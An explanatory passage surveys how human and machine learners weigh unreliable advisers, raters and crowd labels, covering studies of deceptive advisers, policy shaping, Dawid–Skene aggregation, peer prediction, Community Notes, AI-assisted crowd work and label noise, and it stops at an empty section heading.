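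Claims can also change how much weight people give to their own results. Schiffer, Siletti and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive behaviour and feedback processing integrate experience and instruction in reinforcement learning*, asked people to learn which key went with each picture, using feedback that was right 75% of the time. The correct keys could switch without warning partway through a block. People adapted to a switch faster when the experimenters had told them that the rules would probably change, or that the feedback was reliable. In the reliability experiment, the researchers compared blocks in which the feedback was equally accurate and only its description differed. These instructions were mostly honest, but a dishonest source could exploit the same effect. For example, a technician who wants to protect a lie about a valve could first tell the agent that its flow sensor is faulty.

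### An adviser whose motives change

An adviser who gives hundreds of tips can be honest for a while and then stop. Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, studied this with 16 pairs of men. In each pair, the player predicted whether a lottery would come up blue or green in each of 192 trials. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which ranged from 55:45 to 75:25. The adviser saw a hint that was right 80% of the time, then advised the player by holding up a blue or green card.

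The player gained a point for each correct prediction and lost one for each mistake. He earned a bonus for finishing above 65 points and a larger one for finishing above 115. The adviser earned his largest bonus if the player finished between 35 and 50, and a smaller one if the player finished between 95 and 110. The adviser therefore had reason to help at first, to mislead the player once the score reached 35, and to help again if the player got past 50 anyway. The player knew that the adviser had incentives and that they might change, but not what they were.

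Nine advisers followed roughly this plan, and 74% of their recommendations were correct. Four tried to help throughout and were correct 85% of the time. The other three tried to confuse the player from the start and were correct only 56% of the time. They were the only advisers to earn the largest bonus. Their players learned to ignore them, but then had only the pie chart to go on. A player who always follows the chart will be right 65% of the time and finish with about 58 points, too few for any bonus.

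To find out how the players judged their advisers, the researchers fitted 12 models to their choices. The best one, the *hierarchical Gaussian filter*, has three levels. At the bottom is whether a given piece of advice is correct. Above it is the adviser's current tendency to be correct, $x_2$, which drifts over time. At the top is *volatility*, which is how fast that tendency is drifting. After each trial the player revises his estimate $\mu_2$ of the tendency:

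$$\mu_2 \leftarrow \mu_2 + \frac{u - \hat{\mu}_1}{\pi_2}, \qquad \pi_2 = \frac{1}{\sigma_2 + v} + \hat{\mu}_1(1 - \hat{\mu}_1)$$

Here $u$ is 1 if the advice was correct and 0 if not, and $\hat{\mu}_1 = 1/(1+e^{-\mu_2})$ is the player's expected probability that the advice would be correct. The variance $\sigma_2$ measures his uncertainty about the adviser after the previous trial, and $v$ is the uncertainty added by possible drift. $v$ grows with volatility, so the more volatile the adviser seems, the smaller $\pi_2$ is and the larger the revision.

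Suppose a player expects correct advice 80% of the time, with $\sigma_2 = 0.5$, and the adviser is then wrong. The player's expectation drops to 72% if the adviser has seemed steady ($v = 0.1$), and to 49% if he has seemed changeable ($v = 2$). An error by a steady adviser is probably just a bad hint, but one by a changeable adviser may mean that he has switched sides. Simpler models with a fixed learning rate explained the choices much less well.

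The hierarchical model describes what players did, which was not always sensible. In the best-fitting version, a player takes a weighted average of the probability shown by the pie chart and his trust in the advice, with a mean weight of about 0.39 on the advice. Averaging wastes information here, as it did with the two forecasters. If the chart gives blue a 75% chance and an adviser who is right 80% of the time also recommends blue, the weighted average is about 77%, but multiplying the odds gives 92%. None of the 12 models multiplied the odds, so the comparison can't show whether any players did.

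A control task suggests that players also missed a simpler strategy, betting against advice that is usually wrong. The adviser wore a blindfold and drew his recommendations from six decks of cards, some right 80% of the time and the others 20%. Players could see which deck each card came from, so both kinds of deck were equally useful. But they predicted only 64% of outcomes correctly, about what the pie chart alone would have given them, compared with 73% with a sighted adviser.

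The pie chart spared players from having to learn the odds. Diaconescu, Stecy and colleagues (2020), in *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, removed it, so that participants had to infer the odds from the cards they had already seen. They also staked between one and ten points on each prediction. The experimenters varied how stable the advice was and, separately, how stable the card odds were. In the model that fitted best, people weighed advice against private evidence by *precision*, the inverse of uncertainty. Leaving aside a personal bias towards or against advice, the weight on the advice is

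$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{advice}}}{\pi_{\text{advice}} + \pi_{\text{cards}}}$$

When advice was volatile, people followed it less and bet less. Volatility in the advice affected them more than volatility in the cards. In a simulation, a player who ignored volatility finished an average of 21.6 points behind one who tracked it.

In these tasks the private evidence could be noisy or out of date, but the cards never gave false information. The precision rule does not protect against evidence that is consistent but wrong, such as the readings from the jammed flow sensor.

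People may also bring expectations that the evidence doesn't fully correct. Charlton, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, gave 43 people a version with recorded advice, in which a long volatile phase separated two stable ones. In the best of the models they compared, a person's estimate of volatility keeps drifting back towards a personal baseline, whatever the adviser does. Someone whose baseline is high would keep expecting a reliable adviser to change.

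### Approval as evidence about an action

For an artificial learner, the simplest kind of advice is a trainer who approves or disapproves of what it just did. The methods that add this feedback to the reward, or fade it out on a schedule, never ask how often the trainer is right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), proposed treating each judgment as evidence about whether the action was the right one. Suppose the trainer's judgment is correct with probability $C$, the errors are independent, and the learner starts with no opinion. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the action is good by $C/(1-C)$, and each disapproval divides them by the same amount. If approvals outnumber disapprovals by $d$, the probability that the action is good is

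$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^d}{C^d + (1-C)^d}$$

With $C = 0.8$ and $d = 3$, the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of about 0.98. The learner also uses its own rewards to estimate how likely each action is to be best, and multiplies the two sets of probabilities. If its own results give an action a probability of 0.1, three net approvals raise it to about 0.88. If the trainer then leaves and the action keeps failing, the learner's results can lower the probability again. The trainer's influence therefore depends on how much evidence the learner has of its own.

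A NeurIPS reviewer objected that counting right and wrong labels still amounts to turning them into values, which the paper said it avoided. The objection is fair arithmetically, but $d$ measures evidence. Adding it to a reward would confuse how sure the trainer is with how much the action is worth.

The formula works only with the right $C$. If the learner assumes 0.8 but the trainer is right 60% of the time, three net approvals justify a probability of only 0.77. The error grows with more feedback. Ten net approvals justify odds of about 58 to 1, but the learner will compute odds of more than a million to one. It will then take a very long time to correct its estimate from its own rewards.

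If $C$ is exactly one half, the formula returns 0.5 for any $d$, and the learner rightly ignores the trainer. Below one half, approval counts against an action, just as a consistent liar's word counts against a claim. With $C = 0.2$, three net approvals mean that the action is good with probability below 0.02. If $C$ is really 0.3, a good action will get about 6 approvals and 14 disapprovals in 20 judgments. A learner that assumes $C = 0.8$ will then wrongly conclude that the odds are about 65,000 to 1 against the action being good.

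A learner could estimate $C$ from its own results by counting how often the trainer correctly judged actions that the learner has already found to be good or bad. If the trainer was right on 40 out of 50, $C$ is about 0.8. But those actions are likely to be the easy ones, and the trainer may do worse on the rest, which are the ones the learner needs help with. The trainer's errors are also not independent, as with the jammed sensor's repeated readings, because a trainer who misunderstands one manoeuvre will disapprove of it every time. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the count for each action with a neural network that generalises from feedback in similar situations and treats the true quality of an action as hidden. Their method matched or beat the methods they compared it with in simulation, but the network will also generalise a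 trainer's misunderstandings.

### Choosing among several advisers

A learner with several advisers might keep returning to whichever has served it best. *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (Mesto and Cruz, 2025) tested such a rule with five artificial teachers, each of which had learned to reach the same corner of a grid under different rewards. One had received 100 points for arriving and lost 0.1 per step, while the most cautious had received 5 points and lost 0.05 per step. The learner consulted the teacher with the highest total reward so far. Over 1,250 runs, it chose the cautious teacher 93% of the time and the 100-point teacher 1.5% of the time.

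Mesto and Cruz interpret this as risk aversion that emerges without anyone programming it, and suggest that it might make robots safer. They argue that because early attempts mostly fail, a teacher with small step penalties loses the least, gets chosen more often and builds up a lead. This can't fully explain the result, because another teacher had a smaller step penalty (0.01) and a larger reward (10) than the cautious teacher, yet it and two others together received about 5% of the choices.

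A running total of rewards is a poor measure of a teacher because it mixes how good the advice was with how often the learner asked for it. If one teacher's advice has earned 5 points and the learner has never consulted a second teacher, the totals are 5 and 0, so the learner returns to the first even if the second's advice would have earned 100. People get stuck in the same way when they believe an option is bad and so never test it. Using average rewards and occasionally trying the other teachers would largely avoid this problem.

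In a separate experiment, Mesto and Cruz gave every teacher the same rewards and moved the goal every ten episodes. The learner succeeded 85% of the time with teachers who were always available and right, compared with 18% without teachers. When teachers were available 60% of the time and right 60% of the time, success fell to 52%. When both figures were 20%, the learner did no better than it did without teachers.

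The paper's 0.6 threshold for useful advice depends on two design choices. When a teacher was wrong, it recommended the worst available action, and the learner always did what the teacher recommended. A teacher that names the worst action 80% of the time is very informative to a learner that has noticed the pattern. This learner obeyed its teachers without checking how their past advice had turned out, so such a teacher could only harm it.

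### Weighting raters by a trusted check

When most advisers share a bias, comparing them with one another won't reveal it. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, propose an algorithm for this case, *Epistemic Source Alignment*, which compares each rater with a trusted check that is available only now and then. It works as follows:

1. The learner gives each of its $M$ raters an equal weight, $w_m = 1/M$.
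2. It takes an action, and every rater $m$ returns a score $y_m$.
3. On a small share of steps, about 10% in the experiments, it also obtains a trusted score $z$. It computes each rater's loss, $\ell_m = |y_m - z|$, multiplies that rater's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell_m}$, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The rate $\eta$ sets how harshly it punishes disagreement.
4. It takes the weighted average of the scores, $\sum_m w_m y_m$, as its reward and learns from that in the usual way.

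Step 3 is a form of Bayesian updating. If exactly one rater is reliable, and large errors by that rater are exponentially less likely than small ones, each rater's weight is the probability that they are the reliable one.

Suppose the biased raters' average loss exceeds the truthful raters' by at least a margin $\gamma$. Each check then shrinks the ratio of biased to truthful weight by a factor of at least $e^{-\eta\gamma}$, so after $n$ checks

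$$\frac{W_{\text{biased}}}{W_{\text{truthful}}} \le \frac{M_{\text{biased}}}{M_{\text{truthful}}}\; e^{-\eta\gamma n}$$

With eight biased raters, two truthful ones, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, the right-hand side is $4e^{-0.2n}$. The ratio starts at 4 and falls to 0.54 after ten checks, 0.07 after twenty and 0.01 after about 30. If the learner checks one step in ten, 30 checks take about 300 steps. The size of the majority has little effect on the number of checks needed. With 80 biased raters and two truthful ones, the ratio would reach 0.01 after about 42 checks.

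The first experiment used a grid with a goal worth 20 points, patches of lava worth −50, and a square of "candy" that was really worth −0.1. Eight in ten raters scored the candy at +10. A learner that averaged the scores went for the candy, and so did one that took the median, because the median rater was biased. The new algorithm found a safe route to the goal.

It did so because the biased raters also lied about the lava, scoring it at −1, and lava was what the learner checked. Their loss there was 49, so with $\eta = 0.5$ a single check cut their weight by a factor of more than ten billion. If they had lied only about candy, the lava checks would have revealed no errors and the learner would have kept chasing candy. The margin $\gamma$ has to hold on what the learner can check, and the resulting trust is useful only if raters behave the same way on everything else.

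In the second experiment, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forwards while 80% of its raters penalised movement. Averaging the scores taught it to stand still. With the new algorithm, it hopped about as well as a robot trained on the true reward. The paper describes the check as a simple test of whether the robot was making progress, but its list of settings gives the signal as the true reward. So on one step in ten, the learner had access to the reward it was trying to recover, which comes to about 5,000 true rewards over the 50,000 steps of training. The paper doesn't report how well a robot would have done by learning from those alone.

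The third experiment involved no movement, and the learner chose among ten options with the help of ten raters. It compared the algorithm with the Dawid–Skene method, which infers each rater's accuracy from agreement with the others. The Dawid–Skene method did very well with 20% of the raters biased but performed badly at 60%, while the new algorithm kept working as long as some raters were truthful. Both failed when every rater was biased. Ghasemi and Crowley say that their learner's trust in all the raters then falls to zero and it chooses at random, which would at least be harmless. But trust can't fall to zero for every rater in the algorithm as they describe it, because it rescales the weights to add up to 1 after every check. It would instead give the most weight to whichever biased rater disagreed with the check least.

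This method depends on the check being unbiased. Suppose the truth is 0, truthful raters report 0, biased raters report 1, and a faulty check reads 0.7. Each check then gives the truthful raters a loss of 0.7 and the biased raters a loss of 0.3, a margin of 0.4 in favor of the biased raters. After 30 checks, the biased raters outweigh the truthful ones by about 1,600 to 1. With accurate readings, the same number of checks would have removed the biased raters. The agent with the jammed sensor came to distrust the honest technician in the same way.

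Even with a perfect check, the algorithm can favour the wrong raters. The loss is the size of the error, whatever its direction, so a truthful rater whose scores are off by 2 in either direction loses more than a biased rater who always adds 1. The algorithm will drop the truthful rater, although that rater's scores are correct on average. A running average of the signed errors, $y_m - z$, would distinguish the two, because the truthful rater's errors would average out.

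A theorem in the paper covers raters who adapt. If the check's typical error is $\sigma$, a rater whose average bias exceeds $2\sigma$ will fit the check worse than a truthful rater and lose influence. Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that raters who keep their influence are no longer effectively adversarial. But a bias within the limit can still reverse a choice between two actions whose true values differ by less than the bias. And because the limit applies to average bias, a rater can score honestly in nearly every situation and lie heavily in a rare one.

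The weights also count old checks as much as new ones, which is a weakness against raters who turn dishonest later, like the advisers who helped until the player reached 35 points. Suppose a rater's loss is 0.4 lower than an honest rater's on each of 100 checks, then 0.4 higher on each check after that. The honest rater needs another 100 checks to catch up. If the learner instead discounts all past losses by 5% at each new check, the honest rater needs only 14. But discounting also limits how much evidence can build up against any rater. In the example with eight biased raters and two truthful ones, the ratio of biased to truthful weight would never fall below about 7%.

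## Honest mistakes: combining labels from a crowd

Ghasemi and Crowley's learner had a trusted score to compare its raters with. A company that buys labels usually has little to check them against, because it doesn't already know the answers. It can instead give each item to several people and combine their answers. If their mistakes are honest and independent, this removes most of the errors and can also show how accurate each person is.

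### Majority vote

The simplest method is to take the most common label. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states his theorem for voters who choose between two answers and are each independently right with the same probability $p$, above one half. As an odd-numbered group grows, the probability that its majority is right rises towards 1. With $p = 0.6$, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. With $p = 0.4$, larger groups do worse, and the majority in a group of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

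Voters who are kept apart can still make the same mistakes, like the technicians who all learned from the same outdated diagram. Suppose labellers are right 90% of the time on clear photographs, but one photograph in five has a misleading shadow, and on those they are right only 30% of the time. Each labeller is then right 78% of the time overall. A majority of five is right about 83% of the time, but adding more labellers makes the result slightly worse. A very large crowd is right only 80% of the time, because it gets every clear photograph right and every misleading one wrong. If the labellers' errors were independent, a crowd that large would almost never be wrong.

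The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the theorem's two conditions. Labels are independent only among items that are alike in every influence the labellers share, including the shadows. But once the items are sorted that finely, most people will be wrong about some kinds.

### Estimating accuracy without the answers

Majority vote also counts a careful worker the same as a careless one. Suppose a worker who is 90% accurate says a photograph shows a cat, two workers who are 60% accurate say it doesn't, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The odds for "cat" are 9 to 1 from the first worker, and the other two each divide them by 1.5:

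$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

Suppose a worker who is right 90% of the time says a photograph shows a cat, and two workers who are each right 60% of the time say it doesn't. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the workers err independently, the photograph shows a cat with probability 0.8, despite the two-to-one vote against. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, prove that the best rule for independent workers is a weighted vote, where a worker with accuracy $p$ gets weight $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Under this rule, it would take six 60% workers to outvote the 90% one.

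This requires knowing the accuracies. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them from the labels alone. Their example was a patient's medical record, where several doctors may note different answers to the same question and nobody knows the true answer.

The model gives each worker $j$ a *confusion matrix*, a table whose entry $\theta_{j,k,l}$ is the probability that the worker answers $l$ when the true label is $k$. This allows for one-sided errors. A worker might recognise nearly every cat but also call half the foxes cats. The model also has a prevalence $\pi_k$, the share of items whose true label is $k$. It assumes that once the true label is fixed, the workers' answers are independent. Let $T_{ik}$ be the current probability that item $i$ has true label $k$, and $y_{ij}$ the answer that worker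 $j$ gave for it. The procedure is then:

1. Start with the votes, setting $T_{ik}$ to the share of item $i$'s labels that say $k$.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were correct, and estimate the prevalences and each worker's confusion matrix from the $I$ items. For each worker, the sums run over the items that worker labelled:

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{I}\sum_i T_{ik}, \qquad \theta_{j,k,l} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} T_{ik}}{\sum_i T_{ik}}$$

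3. Treat the matrices as correct, and use Bayes' theorem to estimate the labels again, rescaling so that each item's probabilities add up to 1:

$$T_{ik} \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A worker who often chooses the losing answer gets a poor matrix in step 2 and so counts for less in step 3. Some labels then change, which changes the other workers' matrices.

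In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter work through an item with two possible categories, the first of which covers only 20% of items. Two annotators choose the first category and one chooses the second. The two who choose the first category do so 75% and 65% of the time when it is correct, and 40% and 30% of the time when it isn't. The third annotator is more accurate in both cases. The probability of the first category is only 0.11, even though most of the annotators chose it. Like the technician who reported every valve as open, an annotator who chooses the first category 90% of the time whatever the item shows has no effect on the result.

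They used the method to label word meanings with up to 25 crowd workers per item, at less than half the cost of the conventional approach. The model assigned high probability to one label for most items, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed. Those probabilities are reliable only to the extent that the independence assumption holds. But they are right that agreement scores are a poor alternative. Two annotators who are always wrong about a yes-or-no question agree perfectly. And if 95% of items belong to one category, two independent annotators who are each 90% accurate score only about 0.25 on Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

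With ten categories, a full matrix has 90 free numbers per worker, so it needs a lot of data. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that such models often overfit small datasets. A simpler version gives each worker a single accuracy. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes another extension, GLAD, which adds the difficulty of each item, so everyone is close to guessing on very hard items. This suits blurred photographs better than misleading ones, where most people make the same mistake.

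### Mirror images and shared errors

It may seem impossible to learn who is accurate without a single known answer. Bonald and Combes show why it isn't. They define a worker's reliability as $r = 2p - 1$, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. If two answers are equally common and errors are independent, the correlation between workers $i$ and $j$ is $C_{ij} = r_i r_j$. With three workers,

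$$r_1^2 = \frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{C_{23}}$$

The 90% worker and the two 60% workers have reliabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The 90% worker agrees with each 60% worker on 58% of items, and the two 60% workers agree with each other on 52%. The correlations are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so $r_1^2 = 0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64$ and $r_1$ is either 0.8 or −0.8.

Three workers who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time would agree and disagree exactly as often as three who are right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time, so the labels alone can't distinguish the two cases. Every solution has a counterpart with all the labels reversed, and the Dawid–Skene procedure can arrive at either. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, choose the solution in which workers are right more than half the time on average. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model*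 (2019) starts the search by treating workers as nearly perfect, which has a similar effect. Both choices assume that the average worker is better than chance, so they pick the wrong solution if most of the crowd is reliably wrong, whether through confusion or on purpose.

Shared errors cause more trouble in practice. Suppose three workers copy their answers from the same guide, which is right 70% of the time, and two others work alone and are right 90% of the time. The three always agree, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100%. It scores the other two by how often they match the guide, which is 66% of the time. The better workers get the worse scores, and collecting more items makes these estimates more precise without correcting them.

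Knowing everyone's true accuracy would not fix this. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct a case with three annotators in which a method that assumes independence has the correct accuracies and is still almost certain of the wrong label. Their own model adds a term for each pair. If $J_j$ is 1 when annotator $j$ says yes and 0 otherwise, the log-odds of "yes" are

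$$b_0 + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk} J_j J_k$$

A negative $b_{jk}$ means that two yeses from a linked pair of annotators count for less than two yeses from an unlinked pair. On three real datasets, with six language models as annotators, this method did better than the classical ones. But accurate annotators also agree with one another, and the pattern of agreement is the only evidence for distinguishing copying from competence. That pattern doesn't help when all the annotators make the same error.

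Gao and Zhou conclude from their comparison that if most of the crowd guesses at random and a few workers are good, Dawid–Skene finds the good workers and majority vote fails. They also conclude that majority vote is more robust when Dawid–Skene's assumptions are wrong.

### Gold questions, repeats and payments

A requester who knows some of the answers can mix those items, called *gold questions*, in with the rest to check each worker's accuracy. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb from earlier work that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For 400 labels that means 20 gold questions, which is enough to catch someone who is guessing but not to rank good workers. A worker who gets 16 of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy between 58% and 92%.

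Workers may also learn to recognise gold questions if the requester reuses a small pool. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend gold questions that look like ordinary ones and have nearly certain answers. The answers need to be nearly certain because if attentive people choose the first of two answers only 60% of the time, it takes many questions to distinguish them from people answering at random. In their experiments on Prolific, a website for recruiting paid participants, such questions revealed more about annotators' behaviour than standard attention checks did. However, they mostly measure effort, and as with a trainer's record on easy actions, a good score may not carry over to difficult questions.

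Repeating an item shows whether a worker gives the same answer twice. This check doesn't require a known answer, but a worker who makes the same mistake every time will pass it. *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment* (2022) placed five gold videos, which have known answers, in the first half of each session and five repeated videos in the second half.

*Peer prediction* pays workers according to how well their answers predict other workers' answers. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) describes two practical problems with the original form. The requester has to know in advance how workers' information is related, and workers may earn as much or more by coordinating on something other than the truth. If agreement alone earned money, for example, everyone could get paid by answering "yes" to everything. Participants in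 laboratory tests did not always tell the truth.

Later versions subtract the rate at which two workers' answers to unrelated questions match. If both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally common, two honest workers who are each 80% accurate agree on the same question 68% of the time. Their answers to unrelated questions match 50% of the time, so each worker scores 0.18. If both always say "yes", their answers match 100% of the time in both comparisons, so each scores 0.

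The *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a guess at how many others will give each answer. It rewards good guesses and answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of workers say that a photograph shows a wolf and 60% say a dog, but the typical prediction was 25% for "wolf". The answer "wolf" then scores $\ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47$ and "dog" scores $\ln(0.60/0.75) = -0.22$. This is meant to encourage honesty, because people who believe something tend to expect that belief to be more common than others do, so an honest answer is the most likely to exceed the crowd's prediction. Prelec's proof needs a large crowd whose members reason from the same starting beliefs. Real workers may not, and the second question adds to their work.

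### Disagreement that is not error

All of these methods assume that each item has one correct label. That is true of a photograph of a wolf, but people can disagree about whether a joke is offensive even when they understand the question and have all the relevant information.

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, examined this with a dataset of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Experts in trust and safety and a large, varied crowd each rated the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. Their disagreements varied with the topic and structure of the conversation, which random slips would not do. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements to differences in expertise. The experts know the company's policies, while members of the crowd know from their own lives how certain remarks affect people. They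 cite an earlier study in which members of a community spotted gang-related items in Twitter images that trained social work students had missed. If the students' labels had been the gold standard, the community members would have looked inaccurate.

Combining such ratings can hide a group's view. Suppose 30% of raters, mostly from one community, find a reply unsafe. A majority vote labels it safe. Dawid–Skene may also estimate that these raters are biased towards "unsafe", and so give their objections less weight on every other reply.

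Keeping the full distribution of labels preserves this information. A developer may want to treat a reply that 30% of people find unsafe differently from one that nobody finds unsafe. But a chatbot has to either send the reply or not, and a company's policy may give a definite answer that the crowd doesn't know. The distribution also mixes real differences of opinion with carelessness and spam. Showing raters the same item twice helps separate these, because a rater who changes their answer was probably unsure or inattentive, while one who repeats a minority answer probably means it.

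The better practice is to store every label with a record of who gave it, and to combine the labels only when a decision requires a single one. The developer then has to state the rule for combining them, such as blocking a reply if a fifth of any group objects. Majority vote is also a rule about whose objections count, but a developer can easily apply it without noticing that.

### Community Notes

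Community Notes, on the social network X, is a large working system that treats disagreement between groups as something to model. Users write notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. In its basic published form, the algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

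$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $i_u$ is higher for users who rate generously. The product $f_u f_n$ is large and positive when the user's viewpoint matches the note's slant, and negative when they are opposed. The term $i_n$ measures the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. The algorithm estimates all of these from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics. It penalises large values of $i_n$ more heavily than large viewpoint terms, so a note gets a high $i_n$ only when viewpoint can't explain the ratings. X shows a note with the post if $i_n$ reaches about 0.40.

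Suppose 80% of raters have $f_u = 1$, the rest have $f_u = -1$, and $\mu + i_u$ is 0.2 for everyone. One note gets an average rating of 0.95 from the larger side and 0.10 from the smaller, so its overall average is 0.78. If we ignore the penalties, its $i_n$ is 0.325, so X doesn't show it. Another note gets an average of 0.70 from both sides. Its overall average is lower, but its $i_n$ is 0.5, so X shows it. The mirror-image problem does no harm in this model, because reversing the sign of every viewpoint leaves the products, and therefore $i_n$, unchanged.

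Agreement across a political divide is better evidence than agreement within one side, since the two sides are less likely to share the same errors. They can still share some errors, though, and a true note that one side dislikes will stay hidden. In practice, the main problems are that notes appear late or not at all. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues reported in the journal *PNAS* in 2025 that once a note appeared, a post received about 46% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the spread happened before the note appeared. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found the same year that more than 90% of proposed notes never appeared publicly.

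### Workers who answer with AI

Many paid workers now use chatbots to produce their answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded keystrokes, pasting and switching between browser tabs. In the basic five-minute version of the survey, they found signs of AI use for under 10% of people on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, although everyone had an approval rating above 98% on their platform. When they asked one Prolific group not to use AI, they flagged nobody in it. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste lowered the quality of the data.

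These figures are uncertain because Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used AI, and each group had only about 50 people. They also concern written survey answers. The same signs would be harder to find in labelling work, where someone can ask a chatbot for a label and then click a button without pasting any text.

When workers copy their answers from an AI, the crowd's majority answer can become less accurate even if the AI is more accurate than a tired worker. Suppose 11 independent workers are each right 80% of the time. Their majority is wrong about 1% of the time. If six of them instead copy from one AI that is right 90% of the time, the average worker becomes more accurate, but those six form a majority, so the crowd's answer always matches the AI's and is wrong 10% of the time. Gold questions would not reveal the problem to the requester, since the workers who copy would do better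 on them than the honest ones.

Using different AI models only partly restores independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They did so more often if both were accurate, or came from the same developer. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If $n$ judgments have an average correlation $\rho$ beyond what the true answers explain, they carry about as much information as

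$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.3$, ten judgments are worth 2.7, and no number of them is worth more than 3.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about panels of language models that judge other models' work. *JABER* (2026) proposes a way of checking existing labels that keeps two explanations of agreement open as new judgments come in: that the label is right, and that the judges share a bias.

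Peer prediction does worst of all here. Two workers who copy the same AI give matching answers to every question, and their answers to unrelated questions match half the time, so they score 0.5, while the honest pair scored 0.18. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest that the requester ask an AI the same questions and compare workers only across questions that the AI answered the same way. Workers who copy that AI then agree as often on different questions as on the same one, so they score zero. If the AI is right 70% of the time and errs independently of the honest pair, the pair's score falls only from 0.18 to 0.15.

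The correction works best if the requester's AI gives the same answers as the one the workers used. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two sets of subjective labels, with five kinds of language model and simulated cheats. It reliably caught workers who copied some answers and did the rest honestly. A worker who forms an opinion first and then decides whether to replace it with the AI's answer is harder to catch, and they think doing so may take many questions with known answers.

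## Training a model on partly wrong labels

However a company combines its workers' answers, some of the resulting labels will be wrong. The company doesn't always need to find them, because if the errors are random, a learner with enough data can reach the same conclusions as it would from perfect labels. In 2025 and 2026, researchers disagreed about how far this holds for language models that learn to reason from automatic marking.

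### Why random errors cancel

Suppose a set of photographs shows cats and dogs, and a careless clerk flips each label with probability $\eta$, whatever the photograph shows. If photographs with certain features show a cat with probability $q$, their labels say "cat" with probability

$$\tilde{q} = (1-\eta)\,q + \eta\,(1-q) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,q$$

When $\eta$ is below one half, $\tilde{q}$ is above one half exactly when $q$ is, so a learner that always picks the more likely label gives the same answers as it would with clean labels. With $\eta = 0.3$ and $q = 0.9$, for example, the label is still "cat" 66% of the time.

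The flips make a good classifier harder to recognise. A classifier that gets a share $e$ of photographs wrong disagrees with the flipped labels on a share $\eta + (1-2\eta)e$. With $\eta = 0.3$, a perfect classifier disagrees with 30% of the labels and one that makes 5% errors disagrees with 32%, so the 5-point gap between their true error rates shrinks to 2 points. With $\eta = 0.45$, it shrinks to half a point. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as much data.

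Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved in 1988 that a learner choosing from a finite list of rules can succeed at any noise rate $\eta$ below one half by picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The number of examples needed to guarantee success is proportional to $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. This is about 1.6 times as many as with clean labels at 10% noise, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. At 50% noise, the labels carry no information.

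The flips have to be equally likely in both directions. Suppose the clerk labels 40% of dogs as cats but never mislabels a cat. A photograph that shows a cat with probability 0.2 then gets the label "cat" with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. The learner therefore calls it a cat, although it is probably a dog. Someone who chooses which labels to falsify can do far more harm than a clerk with the same error rate.

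### Why networks memorise wrong labels

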